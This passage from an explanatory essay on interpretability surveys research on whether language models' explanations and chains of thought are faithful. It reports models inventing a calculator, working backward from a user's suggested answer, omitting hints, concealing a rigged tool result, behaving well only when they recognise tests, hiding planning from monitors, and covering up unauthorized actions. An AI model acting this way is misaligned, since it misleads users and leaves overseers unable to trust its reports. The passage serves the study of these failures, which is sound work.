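Ordinary training also affects how well a model reports on its internal states. In Lindsey's injection experiment, models that had only been pretrained often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none, and none of them detected real injections more often than they raised false alarms. Some finished models refused to take part. Versions trained to refuse less did better, though some of these also raised many false alarms. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, did best, but capability made little difference among the others.

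Training a model's explanations can change what it does, so explaining and doing are evidently not always separate, even if they were for the sum. Gurnee and colleagues took unfinished tasks by Claude Haiku 4.5, added a request to reflect, and trained the model only on the honest, principled reflection that followed. They then tested it on 27 long transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug, asking it for a progress summary but never for a reflection. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. Removing the J-space directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the score to 0.22.

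On this evidence, language models can sometimes report a single concept or number correctly, and how often they do so depends on the model, its training and the question. Describing a procedure is harder, and none of these experiments shows a model correctly describing a sequence of its own internal steps. Even for a single intervention, the best result is wrong about a third of the time.

Researchers could train a model on attribution graphs of its sums until it replied that it had estimated 92 and looked up the 5. But it might be reciting this explanation just as it recites its current one. To find out, they would have to change the addition features and see whether the explanation also changed.

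## Written reasoning that does not produce the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its sum only after writing "95". A chain of thought comes before the answer, so its steps can help produce the answer, but they don't always. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if the steps it names are the ones that produced the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues traced three short chains of thought in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model performs the calculation it describes. In another, it claims to perform a calculation that the researchers could not find. In the third, it works backwards from an answer that the user suggested.

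### A square root and a cosine

The faithful chain needed the square root of 0.64, which is easy to get from a whole number:

$$\sqrt{0.64} = \frac{\sqrt{64}}{\sqrt{100}} = \frac{8}{10} = 0.8$$

The attribution graph shows that the model got the 8 by computing the square root of 64, as it wrote in its chain of thought. The chain of thought doesn't include how the model knows that the root of 64 is 8, which may be a stored fact like the last digit of 6 + 9.

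The other two chains needed cos(23423), which the model can't work out directly. Someone calculating it by hand would first subtract full turns of the circle. In radians, 23423 is 3,727 full turns plus about 5.568, and the cosine of 5.568 is about 0.755.

In one of these chains, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph shows no sign of a real calculation, and the researchers think the model was guessing. They call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth.

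The researchers can't rule out a calculation that their method missed. They also point out that a guess could draw on statistics, because the cosine of a random angle is most likely to be near 1 or −1. The chance that it falls within 0.1 of either is

$$P(|\cos\theta| > 0.9) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(0.9) \approx 0.29$$

If cosines were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the chance would be 0.10. A model that had learned this pattern could favour some digits over others without computing anything about 23423. The claim about the calculator would be false whether or not the model did this.

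### From the suggested answer back to 0.8

In the remaining chain, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5. This time the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, and 5 × 0.8 is 4.

The written steps go from the cosine to the final answer, but the graph for the 8 in "0.8" goes the other way:

1. Features for "4" get their input from the user's suggested answer.
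2. Features for "5" get theirs from the 5 in the problem and from the phrase "Multiplying this by 5" in the model's response.
3. These lead to features for dividing by 5, and to a group that the researchers label "4 / 5 → 0.8".
4. That group activates "say 8" features, which raise the score of the digit 8.

In other words, the model solves for the value that will make the next step come out right:

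$$5x = 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

The true cosine, 0.755, also rounds to 0.8, so a reader who checked this step to one decimal place with a calculator would find it correct. A correct step therefore doesn't prove that the model did the calculation it describes.

To test the graph, the researchers inhibited each group of features in turn. This weakened the later features in the way they expected from the graph. Some of that agreement follows from how they run interventions, so the changes in the output are better evidence. Inhibiting "say 8" or "4 / 5 → 0.8" made the model less likely to write an 8. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or dividing by 5 also moved its response away from 0.8.

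They then varied the answer the user suggested. If the user suggested 3, for example, a model working backwards would need a cosine of 0.6. In the cosine problem, the model's chain of thought consistently ended at whatever answer the user suggested. In the square root problem, the model did some second-guessing when the user suggested other answers, but it always took the root of 64 to be 8 and reached the correct result.

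This comparison is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence because it doesn't depend on how anyone labelled the features. It also shows that the model does not always adopt a suggested answer. The model used the suggestion when it had no way to do the calculation but not when it could do it, although two problems are too few to establish a rule.

Lindsey and colleagues compare this backward reasoning to the couplet, in which "rabbit" influenced the words before it. A poet would be expected to work backwards from a rhyme, but doing so in a calculation is misleading, because the reader takes the cosine as support for the answer 4 when the model chose the cosine to produce that answer.

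The graph does not show why the model attends to the user's suggestion, because the method holds attention fixed. The researchers guess that features related to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, may be involved. They also chose prompts where they already had a clear idea of what they would find. Without one, it would be much harder to spot a backward route in a long answer.

### How often models leave out a hint

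Researchers can vary a suggested answer with any model because doing so requires no access to activations. They usually ask multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If the hint changes the model's choice but the chain of thought never mentions the hint, the chain of thought has left out something that affected the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) credits Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) with showing that such omissions occur.

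Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length before they answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, mentioned it in 39%.

In another experiment, the Anthropic researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers and did not mention using the hints. This resembles the cosine chain more than a simple omission does, because the written steps support a conclusion they did not produce.

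*Lie to Me* (2026) found the same kind of omission across a range of open-weight reasoning models, with large differences between model families. Models acknowledged hints least often when the hints appealed to an earlier answer (35.5% of cases) or to an expert's opinion (53.9%). The paper had predicted the lowest rates for hints presented as metadata or as part of a grading program, assuming that models would find these harder to detect and acknowledge.

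Written reasoning that doesn't mention the hint isn't always false. The hint may influence the steps, which then lead to the answer. *Thought Branches* lists several ways this could happen. The hint could make the model accept a bad argument that it would otherwise reject, or it could slightly bias many sentences. It could also act at one point, such as when the model frames the question or weighs the evidence at the end. The paper distinguishes these possibilities by cutting the chain at different sentences, having the model continue many times from each cut, and finding where the distribution of answers shifts. In the cosine chain, the graph already points to one place where the hint acts, the digit 8.

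Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that much of what these tests count as unfaithful is merely incomplete. They had models answer each question 128 times and estimated how often at least one of $k$ hint-following answers would mention the hint. When the hint came from a professor, this measure rose to nearly 0.9 at $k = 16$ for a small Gemma 3 model but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. Taking more samples made little difference when the hint was in metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

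These results show that a model can sometimes mention a hint that it usually leaves out. They are less reassuring for someone who reads only one answer. If a model mentions the hint with probability $p$ each time, independently, the chance of at least one mention is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each answer has a probability $p = 0.13$ of mentioning the hint, the probability that at least one of $k = 16$ independent answers mentions it is about 0.89. Zaman and Srivastava's other evidence is more direct. Exame reports that, for some models, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test.

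We also can't tell from the hint tests how often everyday reasoning is unfaithful. Their percentages cover only answers that a planted hint had changed, and in an ordinary conversation nobody knows in advance which influence the model ought to mention. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an example without a planted hint, a maths problem on which Claude Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 even though its written calculations kept arriving at the correct answer, 24. Anthropic's researchers had suspected that the model memorised problems with wrong answers during training.

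### Turning activations into text

Omissions are easier to find if researchers can read what the model represents but does not write. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic used to find a plan for "rabbit" in Opus 4.6, are designed to make this possible. Each consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives the activation from one layer and one token position and writes a description of it. The reconstructor tries to recover the original activation from that description alone.

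Both start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one where the activation came from. To give the verbaliser an activation, the researchers put it in a fixed prompt, in the place of one token's embedding. Training makes the following error as small as possible:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $V(h)$ is the description and $R$ is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns from the difference between its output and the true activation. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction.

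The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The trained pairs reach 0.6 to 0.8, so a few paragraphs of English carry much of the information in the activation but not all of it.

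The error formula does not require the description to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle settle on a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text, then added a penalty for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

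The descriptions do contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source that the passage does not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They could check only claims about the text the model had read, so it is uncertain whether the same patterns hold for claims about what the model is computing.

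Researchers can test whether a description matters to the model's behaviour by editing it. At the line break in the carrot couplet, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and steered Opus 4.6 with the difference between the two outputs. The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", though the steering worked only about half the time. So the plan for "rabbit" that could be decoded at the line break also affected, at least in part, what the model wrote.

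### What Claude Opus 4.6 left unsaid

One case from the tests before Opus 4.6's release is almost the reverse of the imaginary calculator. The user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem, whose answer was 491, and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later used that stored result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and when the model gave its final answer, it attended more strongly to its earlier result than to the tool's. The answer was correct, but it did not come from the tool the user had asked for.

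Some descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers take this as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

In another experiment, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message) stating that even numbers earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions did. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers earn a penalty, and steered the model accordingly, it gave odd numbers more often than with random steering. The edit named no particular number, so the model's representation of the reward seems to have influenced its choice. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could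 not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The most extensive tests concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A test is useless if the model behaves well only when it recognises the test. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. It does not blackmail him. In the published example, its written reasoning never mentions that the situation might be a test, but a description of its activations reads "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

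Nobody can check that description against what the model represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore made changes that should raise or lower the model's suspicion and checked whether the descriptions changed to match. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as aware if at least one description referred to a test. An automated grader made these judgements and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of a sample of 186.

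The method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 sets of test questions. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In real use, the method flagged two of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic staff, and both were conversations about designing tests. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

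They also steered the model along a direction that represents being tested. On all six sets of questions they tried, steering towards it raised the rate and steering away lowered it. This is the weakest of the checks, because it only tests whether the tool can find a concept that was put into the activations. But it does show that the descriptions respond to the activations and not just to the style of the questions.

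Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts in eleven test sets to be more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven sets, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These checks are good evidence that Opus 4.6 can represent a suspicion that it does not write down, but the percentages are still inexact. In the blackmail scenario, the method found awareness less often than the model wrote about it, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. An unwritten thought also makes the written reasoning unfaithful only if it helped to produce the answer. The experiment with even numbers tested for that effect, but these checks did not test whether the suspicion changed what the model did.

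Newer models write more often that they suspect they are being tested. Exame reports that in a study OpenAI published in November 2026, six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real programming work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, two versions of the same model, express this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

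### Solving more without writing it down

Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI researchers compared the company's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that they increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out the intermediate steps in detail. The researchers attribute the change partly to greater ability, and also to the models' design, training methods and efforts to save computing time.

Anthropic treats the same ability as a safety concern. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, lists "opaque reasoning" among the capabilities relevant to the risk. The model's system card (the report published with a new model), as quoted on the personal blog monkfrom.earth, says that Mythos Preview reasons substantially better within a single forward pass, and that this makes it more plausible that harmful planning could happen without appearing in the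 text.

The blog also reports that, in tests where the model carried on with a compromising action, its written reasoning did not match its actions in 65% of cases for Mythos Preview and 5% for Opus 4.6. The figures cover only those tests, so they are not general rates of unfaithful reasoning.

Testing what models can do without written reasoning is a more systematic way to follow the trend. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* has models answer maths problems immediately and estimates how long people would need for the problems that a model solves half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated these human times by judging how long a typical entrant in a school mathematics competition would take. Redwood Research considers the estimates roughly reasonable but would prefer measurements of real people.

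An increase on this measure would mean that the written steps are optional for more problems, as they were for the sum of 36 and 59. It would not show that a model hides anything.

### Problems that need written steps

Written reasoning should be more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. Each layer can use only what earlier layers computed, so a result that first appears in the last layer can return to the first layer only as part of the text.

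A model with 32 layers can therefore take only a limited number of consecutive steps between one written token and the next. If a problem needs more steps than that, some intermediate results have to pass through the chain of thought. Changing those results in the text should then change the answer, a dependence that was missing in the cosine problem.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Farajtabar, 2025) compares models that reason in writing with standard models, given the same amount of computation, on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. The standard models did better on easy puzzles, the models that reason in writing did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both failed completely on the hardest ones. These results suggest that the argument from necessity is strongest for puzzles of medium difficulty. The models tested were from mid-2025, and the boundaries between these ranges have probably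 moved since then. *Boule or Baguette?* (Kempner Institute, 2026) still describes it as unclear when written reasoning helps.

Claude 3.5 Haiku could not compute the cosine of 23423 internally, and its written reasoning was unfaithful because it did not do the calculation in writing either. Reasoning that had produced the cosine would probably include intermediate results, such as the 5.568 left over after subtracting whole turns. A reader can notice that a hard step has no working, even without access to the model's activations. The presence of working is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, since a model could adjust the working to fit an answer.

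Written reasoning may not be fully faithful even when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model may need every calculation it writes and still leave out why it chose one method over another, or that a user's hint decided a close case.

Tests of whether written reasoning helps someone supervise a model have had mixed results. Exame cites tests, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, in which reading the chain of thought helped find problems that a monitor had missed when it saw only the model's actions. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, however, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw the actions alone and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference. The institute warns that models from the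 same family may share blind spots, so a different monitor might have done better.

Developers also have some choice in how much a model needs to write. Inc. Russia reports that earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to check, but its longer reasoning takes more computing power and can make users wait longer.

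## How far the traced mechanisms can be trusted

The finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards to a cosine of 0.8, contrary to the steps it wrote, rests partly on an attribution graph, which describes a stand-in for the model. If the graph is wrong, there is much less evidence that the written reasoning was unfaithful. Most of the other cases also depend on graphs.

Lindsey and colleagues chose their published cases from the prompts where tracing worked, about a quarter of those they tried. They call these cases a biased sample and say that even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. This selection doesn't make an individual graph, such as the Dallas one, less accurate, but it does weaken generalisations from the published cases. Computations that run through a few recognisable features to one clear word are easier to trace than those that run mainly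 through attention, so the published cases probably make the model look simpler than it is.

### What a graph leaves out

Error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder missed, matter most when researchers conclude that a mechanism is absent because they didn't find it. Lindsey and colleagues found no features for a planned word in about half of the poems, but a plan may still have been in the error nodes.

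Because the tracing method freezes attention, it doesn't show how the features for opposites turn "small" into "large", which is the operation the prompt requires. It also doesn't show why the model attended to the user's suggested 4 in the cosine problem.

A graph also leaves out inactive features. Someone who traced only the Michael Jordan prompt could therefore miss the "can't answer" group, because features for known people switch it off. Lindsey and colleagues could compare that prompt with the Batkin prompt, where the group is active. In a less familiar case, researchers may not know which comparison to make.

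Researchers also label and group features by hand, and outside arithmetic they have no grid of sums to check a label against. The blog overview *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that a feature researchers took to mean "God" might be active on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no logical connection to God, and that different teams mapping the same model got different results. This account is second-hand and concerns feature maps in general, not attribution graphs, but a diagram of a refusal circuit would look just as neat if its features were vague.

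### Interventions at several times the normal strength

Many of the confirming experiments pushed features far outside their usual range. The synonym swap needed six times the normal activation. In the open Gemma model, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4 and raised the California features to ten times their original value.

This may only mean that the features hold part of the model's signal. Suppose the Texas features carry a fraction $f$ of everything in the activations that represents Texas, and a researcher multiplies them by $m$. The total signal is then

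$$f m + (1 - f)$$

times what it was, and it reaches zero when $m = -(1-f)/f$. If the features carry half the signal, multiplying them by −1 is enough. If they carry a fifth, it takes −4. The calculation is rough, because a real network doesn't respond in exact proportion. It makes the strong intervention look reasonable, but on these numbers the features in the graph would account for only a fifth of the signal.

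A more worrying possibility is that strong steering triggers responses that the model never uses on ordinary text. This seems to have happened with the "unknown name" feature in Gemma 2, which greatly increased refusals under strong steering but had no measurable effect within its natural range. The doubt applies most to the refusal circuit in Claude, because most of the interventions on it worked only well above normal activation.

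### The right output by another route

A transcoder learns to predict the output of the MLP layers, but it could do so using a computation that the original model does not use. Lindsey and colleagues call this mechanistic unfaithfulness. A chain of steps in the graph may therefore not occur in the original model, even when the transcoder's predictions are correct.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a layer of the original model raises the score of "Austin" by $y = w d$, where $d$ is the strength of the signal for Dallas and $w$ is a fixed weight. A transcoder feature predicts the same quantity as $\hat{y} = w t$, where $t$ is the strength of the signal for Texas. If the two signals are equally strong in every training text, the error $(\hat{y} - y)^2$ is always zero, so training never corrects the feature. The graph would then show a step from Texas to Austin, although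 the original model used the Dallas signal directly.

An intervention can distinguish the original layer from the stand-in. If $t$ is set to 0 while $d$ stays at 1, the original layer adds $w$ and the stand-in adds nothing. Swapping Texas for California was this kind of test on the original model, and the result means that at least part of the model's actual computation goes through the state.

Some interventions are less informative because the researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, a technique called constrained patching, which makes some confirmations before that layer trivial. After that layer, the prediction can fail either because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm a real effect or because the chain of steps doesn't exist.

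Arora and colleagues proposed tracing the model's own neurons, which would avoid the stand-in. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire has since made a much bolder claim about neurons, which *I Can See Everything* quotes and assesses. From preliminary audits of a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, often with minor related ones. He argues that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

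Two people at OpenAI called the work a possible landmark in the field's history, while several interpretability researchers thought it was merely fine. The commentary takes a middle view, accepting that the work is important but objecting that the apparent jump from 1.7% to 90% interpretable neurons rests on figures that are not comparable. Even if the estimate holds up, researchers would still have to label the neurons, group them and explain attention.

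### Readable explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had run many tests without correcting for their number. At a threshold of $p < 0.05$, a thousand tests on pure noise give about 50 false positives.

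*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem that is harder to fix. Its demonstration uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. Although this network had learned nothing about film reviews, a probe on its activations for 300 sentences could predict to some extent whether each was positive or negative. The paper also cites studies that used sparse autoencoders to find apparently meaningful features in random transformers, and others where circuit-finding methods produced explanations of random networks.

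Transcoders are closely related to sparse autoencoders, so readable features alone don't show that a graph describes something the model learned. The Dallas swap is harder to dismiss this way, because a random network doesn't answer "Austin" to begin with, and swapping two groups of features chosen in advance would be very unlikely to make it answer "Sacramento". But even causal tests can mislead if researchers have a lot of freedom in how they match an explanation to the network.

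The paper's deeper objection is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same data. It scores an explanation $e$ by its average error over a set of questions about the network:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(C),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

Here $q$ is a question about the network $C$, such as what it would output if someone changed a certain activation, and $\mu$ sets how much each question counts. $S_e(q)$ is the answer the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures how far that prediction is from the true answer, $q(C)$. If several explanations share the lowest score, we can't use these questions to choose between them.

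Claude might complete the Dallas prompt by going through Texas or by relying on a memorised phrase. Both explanations predict "Austin", so the completion alone can't show which is right. They make different predictions about what happens when California replaces Texas. But some explanations still can't be told apart after many such tests. In networks small enough to search exhaustively, researchers found many incompatible circuits that reproduced the behaviour and were equally simple.

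A network can also contain several mechanisms that can each produce the same answer on their own. Suppressing one may then change little, because another compensates. So although Claude did not apologise when researchers activated the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt, that one failed intervention does not show that the features play no part in declining.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network and reporting how much stronger the result is in the real one. If the result is stronger in the real network than in all $B$ randomised copies, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05. For attribution graphs, a full version of this test would take a lot of computation because each copy would need its own transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 processor-hours for a 2-billion-parameter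 Gemma model, so 20 copies would take 4,200 hours.

An easier control is to change randomly chosen features. When Hanna and Ameisen did this instead of changing the "accountant" features, the effect largely disappeared. This rules out the idea that any change to the network would have worked, though a rival explanation is still possible.

The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. This exemption covers much of Lindsey and colleagues' work, since they present their graphs as hypotheses and compare their method to a microscope. But the statement that Claude plans its rhymes is a claim about the model, so it isn't exempt and needs to be tested.

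### What supports the graphs

Much of the criticism is weaker when an intervention changes what the original model writes. If an intervention makes Claude name a different capital or rewrite a line to end in "green", the change occurs in Claude itself, regardless of what the transcoder missed.

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust a label to suit a result. But they still had to choose an intervention strength and a range of layers for each experiment, and they ran these experiments only on cases they had already picked as interesting.

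Agreement with methods that use no transcoder is more reassuring, because those methods have different faults. Nikankin and colleagues found rules for arithmetic in single neurons, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found circular representations of numbers by fitting waves to the activations. Maar and colleagues shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in 23 models using differences between average activations. Few of the other traced mechanisms have this kind of support.

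### How two leading teams rank this work

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has stopped trying to explain networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that over the previous year the team had shifted to problems that bear directly on the safety of future AI. They had concluded that the field's useful results came from very incomplete understanding, and that even near-complete reverse-engineering was still far off.

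Their experience with sparse autoencoders was part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few features, but it was never clear what a given error meant for understanding the model. They learned more from concrete tasks. For example, they had predicted that a probe built on a few autoencoder features would work better than other probes on unfamiliar kinds of data, and this was mostly false.

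Nanda and colleagues now recommend choosing a measurable task that stands in for the real goal, and trying simple methods such as prompting, steering and probing first. Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests because it had become better at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda's talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), uses this case as an example of simple steering working better than more complex methods.

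This judgement is about which work is useful, and it is little evidence of whether a particular traced mechanism is real. Nanda and colleagues do not claim that ambitious reverse-engineering is useless or should stop, but some readers still thought they had given up too much. One commenter argued that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Another commenter, who had doubted the ambitious programme for years, called the outcome entirely foreseeable.

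*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original goal. It argues that researchers are finding simpler circuits that match the network more rigorously, and that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to understand what is happening.

Anthropic's team, which developed circuit tracing, announced its own change in priorities a year later, on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on breaking networks down into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues to do basic science by studying models at other levels of abstraction.

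According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Methods that examine activations therefore matter more. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators of these incidents want to know what the model was representing when it acted, and they may need an answer before anyone could trace every step.

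### The cases from best to least supported

The ranking below is based mainly on changes in the original model's output, and then on agreement between different methods or research groups. Neighbouring rows could reasonably change places.

| Case | Support | Ground | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition by rough size and last digit | Strong | Features checked on all 10,000 sums; interventions changed the answer; related mechanisms in open models without transcoders | Nobody has isolated how the parts combine |
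| Dallas to Texas to Austin | Strong | Swapping the state changed the capital, in Claude and in Gemma | Unknown share of the direct shortcut |
| "An" before "accountant" | Good | Feature changes beat random controls; steering gave similar results | Weak results in Spanish |
| "Rabbit" planned at the line break | Good | Changing the plan changed the words before the rhyme; 25 further poems | No outside check on Claude |
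| Features shared across languages | Good | English features worked in French and Chinese prompts | Needed six times normal strength; hidden attention step |
| Carrying claimed but not found in the graph | Fairly good | The graph in the same conversation showed the usual addition features | The reason for the false account is a hypothesis |
| Working backwards from a suggested answer | Moderate | The result followed the suggestion; interventions moved the digit | Two problems; hidden attention step |
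| Acronym built from separate letters | Moderate | Reversing one group weakened the expected later groups | One prompt in a research model |
| Rhymes prepared well ahead in open models | Disputed | Steering changes the rhyme in many models | Tests on the same models disagree about the earlier words |
| Declining unless the name is known | Limited | Activating "known answer" features produced invented answers | Strong interventions; one failed; partial mechanism |
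| Guessing the cosine while claiming a calculator | Weak | No calculation appears in the graph | The method may have missed one |

The account of addition is better supported than the account of "rabbit", even though the poem is the more striking demonstration. If the transcoder were badly unfaithful, the work on neurons and dials would still be good evidence that models add with rules and remainders. The evidence for "rabbit" depends much more on experiments by a single company, although those experiments had large and specific effects on the text.

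The conclusion that the model worked backward from the user's suggested number to get the cosine would rank lower if it rested on its graph alone. A test that needs no graph also supports it, because the model's answer changed when the user suggested a different number. The least supported conclusion here is that the model guessed the cosine when it claimed to use a calculator. This depends on the graph showing no calculation, and the graph is known to be incomplete.

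## Whether models only predict the next token

Skeptics of language models' abilities often say the models only predict the next word. Kelsey Piper's column in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), quotes Tyler Austin Harper's claim in The Atlantic that the models produce text by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another." Piper objects that developers train chatbots in other ways after pretraining. One of her readers replied that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage.

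Piper and her reader are partly talking about different things. The phrase can describe what developers trained a model to do, what the model outputs at each step, or what the network computes to produce that output. Piper's objection is mainly about training and her reader's reply is mainly about output, so neither explains what the network computes.

### Writing any text one token at a time

Language models output one token at a time, but that doesn't limit how far ahead they can plan.

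Suppose someone always thinks of a complete two-word answer before writing any of it. They choose "an astronomer" 60% of the time, "a physicist" 30% of the time and "a chemist" 10% of the time. We can describe the same answers one word at a time. The first word is "an" with probability 0.6 and "a" with probability 0.4. After "a", the next word is "physicist" with probability 0.75 and "chemist" with probability 0.25. Multiplying gives back the original figure:

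$$p(\text{a physicist}) = p(\text{a}) \times p(\text{physicist} \mid \text{a}) = 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.3$$

A program that drew one word at a time from these probabilities would write the same answers, equally often, as the person who chose the whole phrase in advance. The chain rule of probability extends this to a text of any length:

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

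The rule holds for every possible distribution over texts, including one over the novels of an author who always decides on the ending first. So outputting one token at a time is no evidence about whether a model plans.

In the example, the right probability for the first word depends on what the second could be. Two answers begin with "a", with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, so the probability of "a" is 0.4. A network doesn't have to add up the possible endings one by one, but its probability for "a" will be right only if it reflects their probabilities.

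Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call the chain rule of probability the most tempting defence of next-token prediction. They point out that the rule guarantees that the right probabilities exist, but that a particular network may be unable to compute them and training may fail to find them.

### How a later word trains an earlier computation

Pretraining can teach a network to compute information that helps it predict later tokens, even though the loss at each position measures only how well it predicted the next one. When the network predicts a token, attention draws on activations from earlier positions. The error therefore depends partly on what the network computed at those positions, so training adjusts that computation too.

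Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out by imagining that the network has a separate copy of its parameters, $\theta_i$, for each position $i$. A real model uses the same parameters everywhere, so training adds up the changes for all the copies:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$. The terms with $j = i$ improve the network's prediction at position $i$. The terms with $j > i$ change the computation at position $i$ to reduce errors at later positions. For example, if the training text contains a couplet, an error on the rhyming word can change what the network computes at the line break.

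In pretraining, however, the text supplies all the words between the line break and the rhyme. A later prediction error can change what the network stores at the line break, but it can't train the network to choose different words in between, because the network didn't choose any. The training signal therefore rewards forward planning directly, but backward planning only through imitation, as when the network learns to predict the "an" that an author wrote before "astronomer".

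### Preparation or by-product

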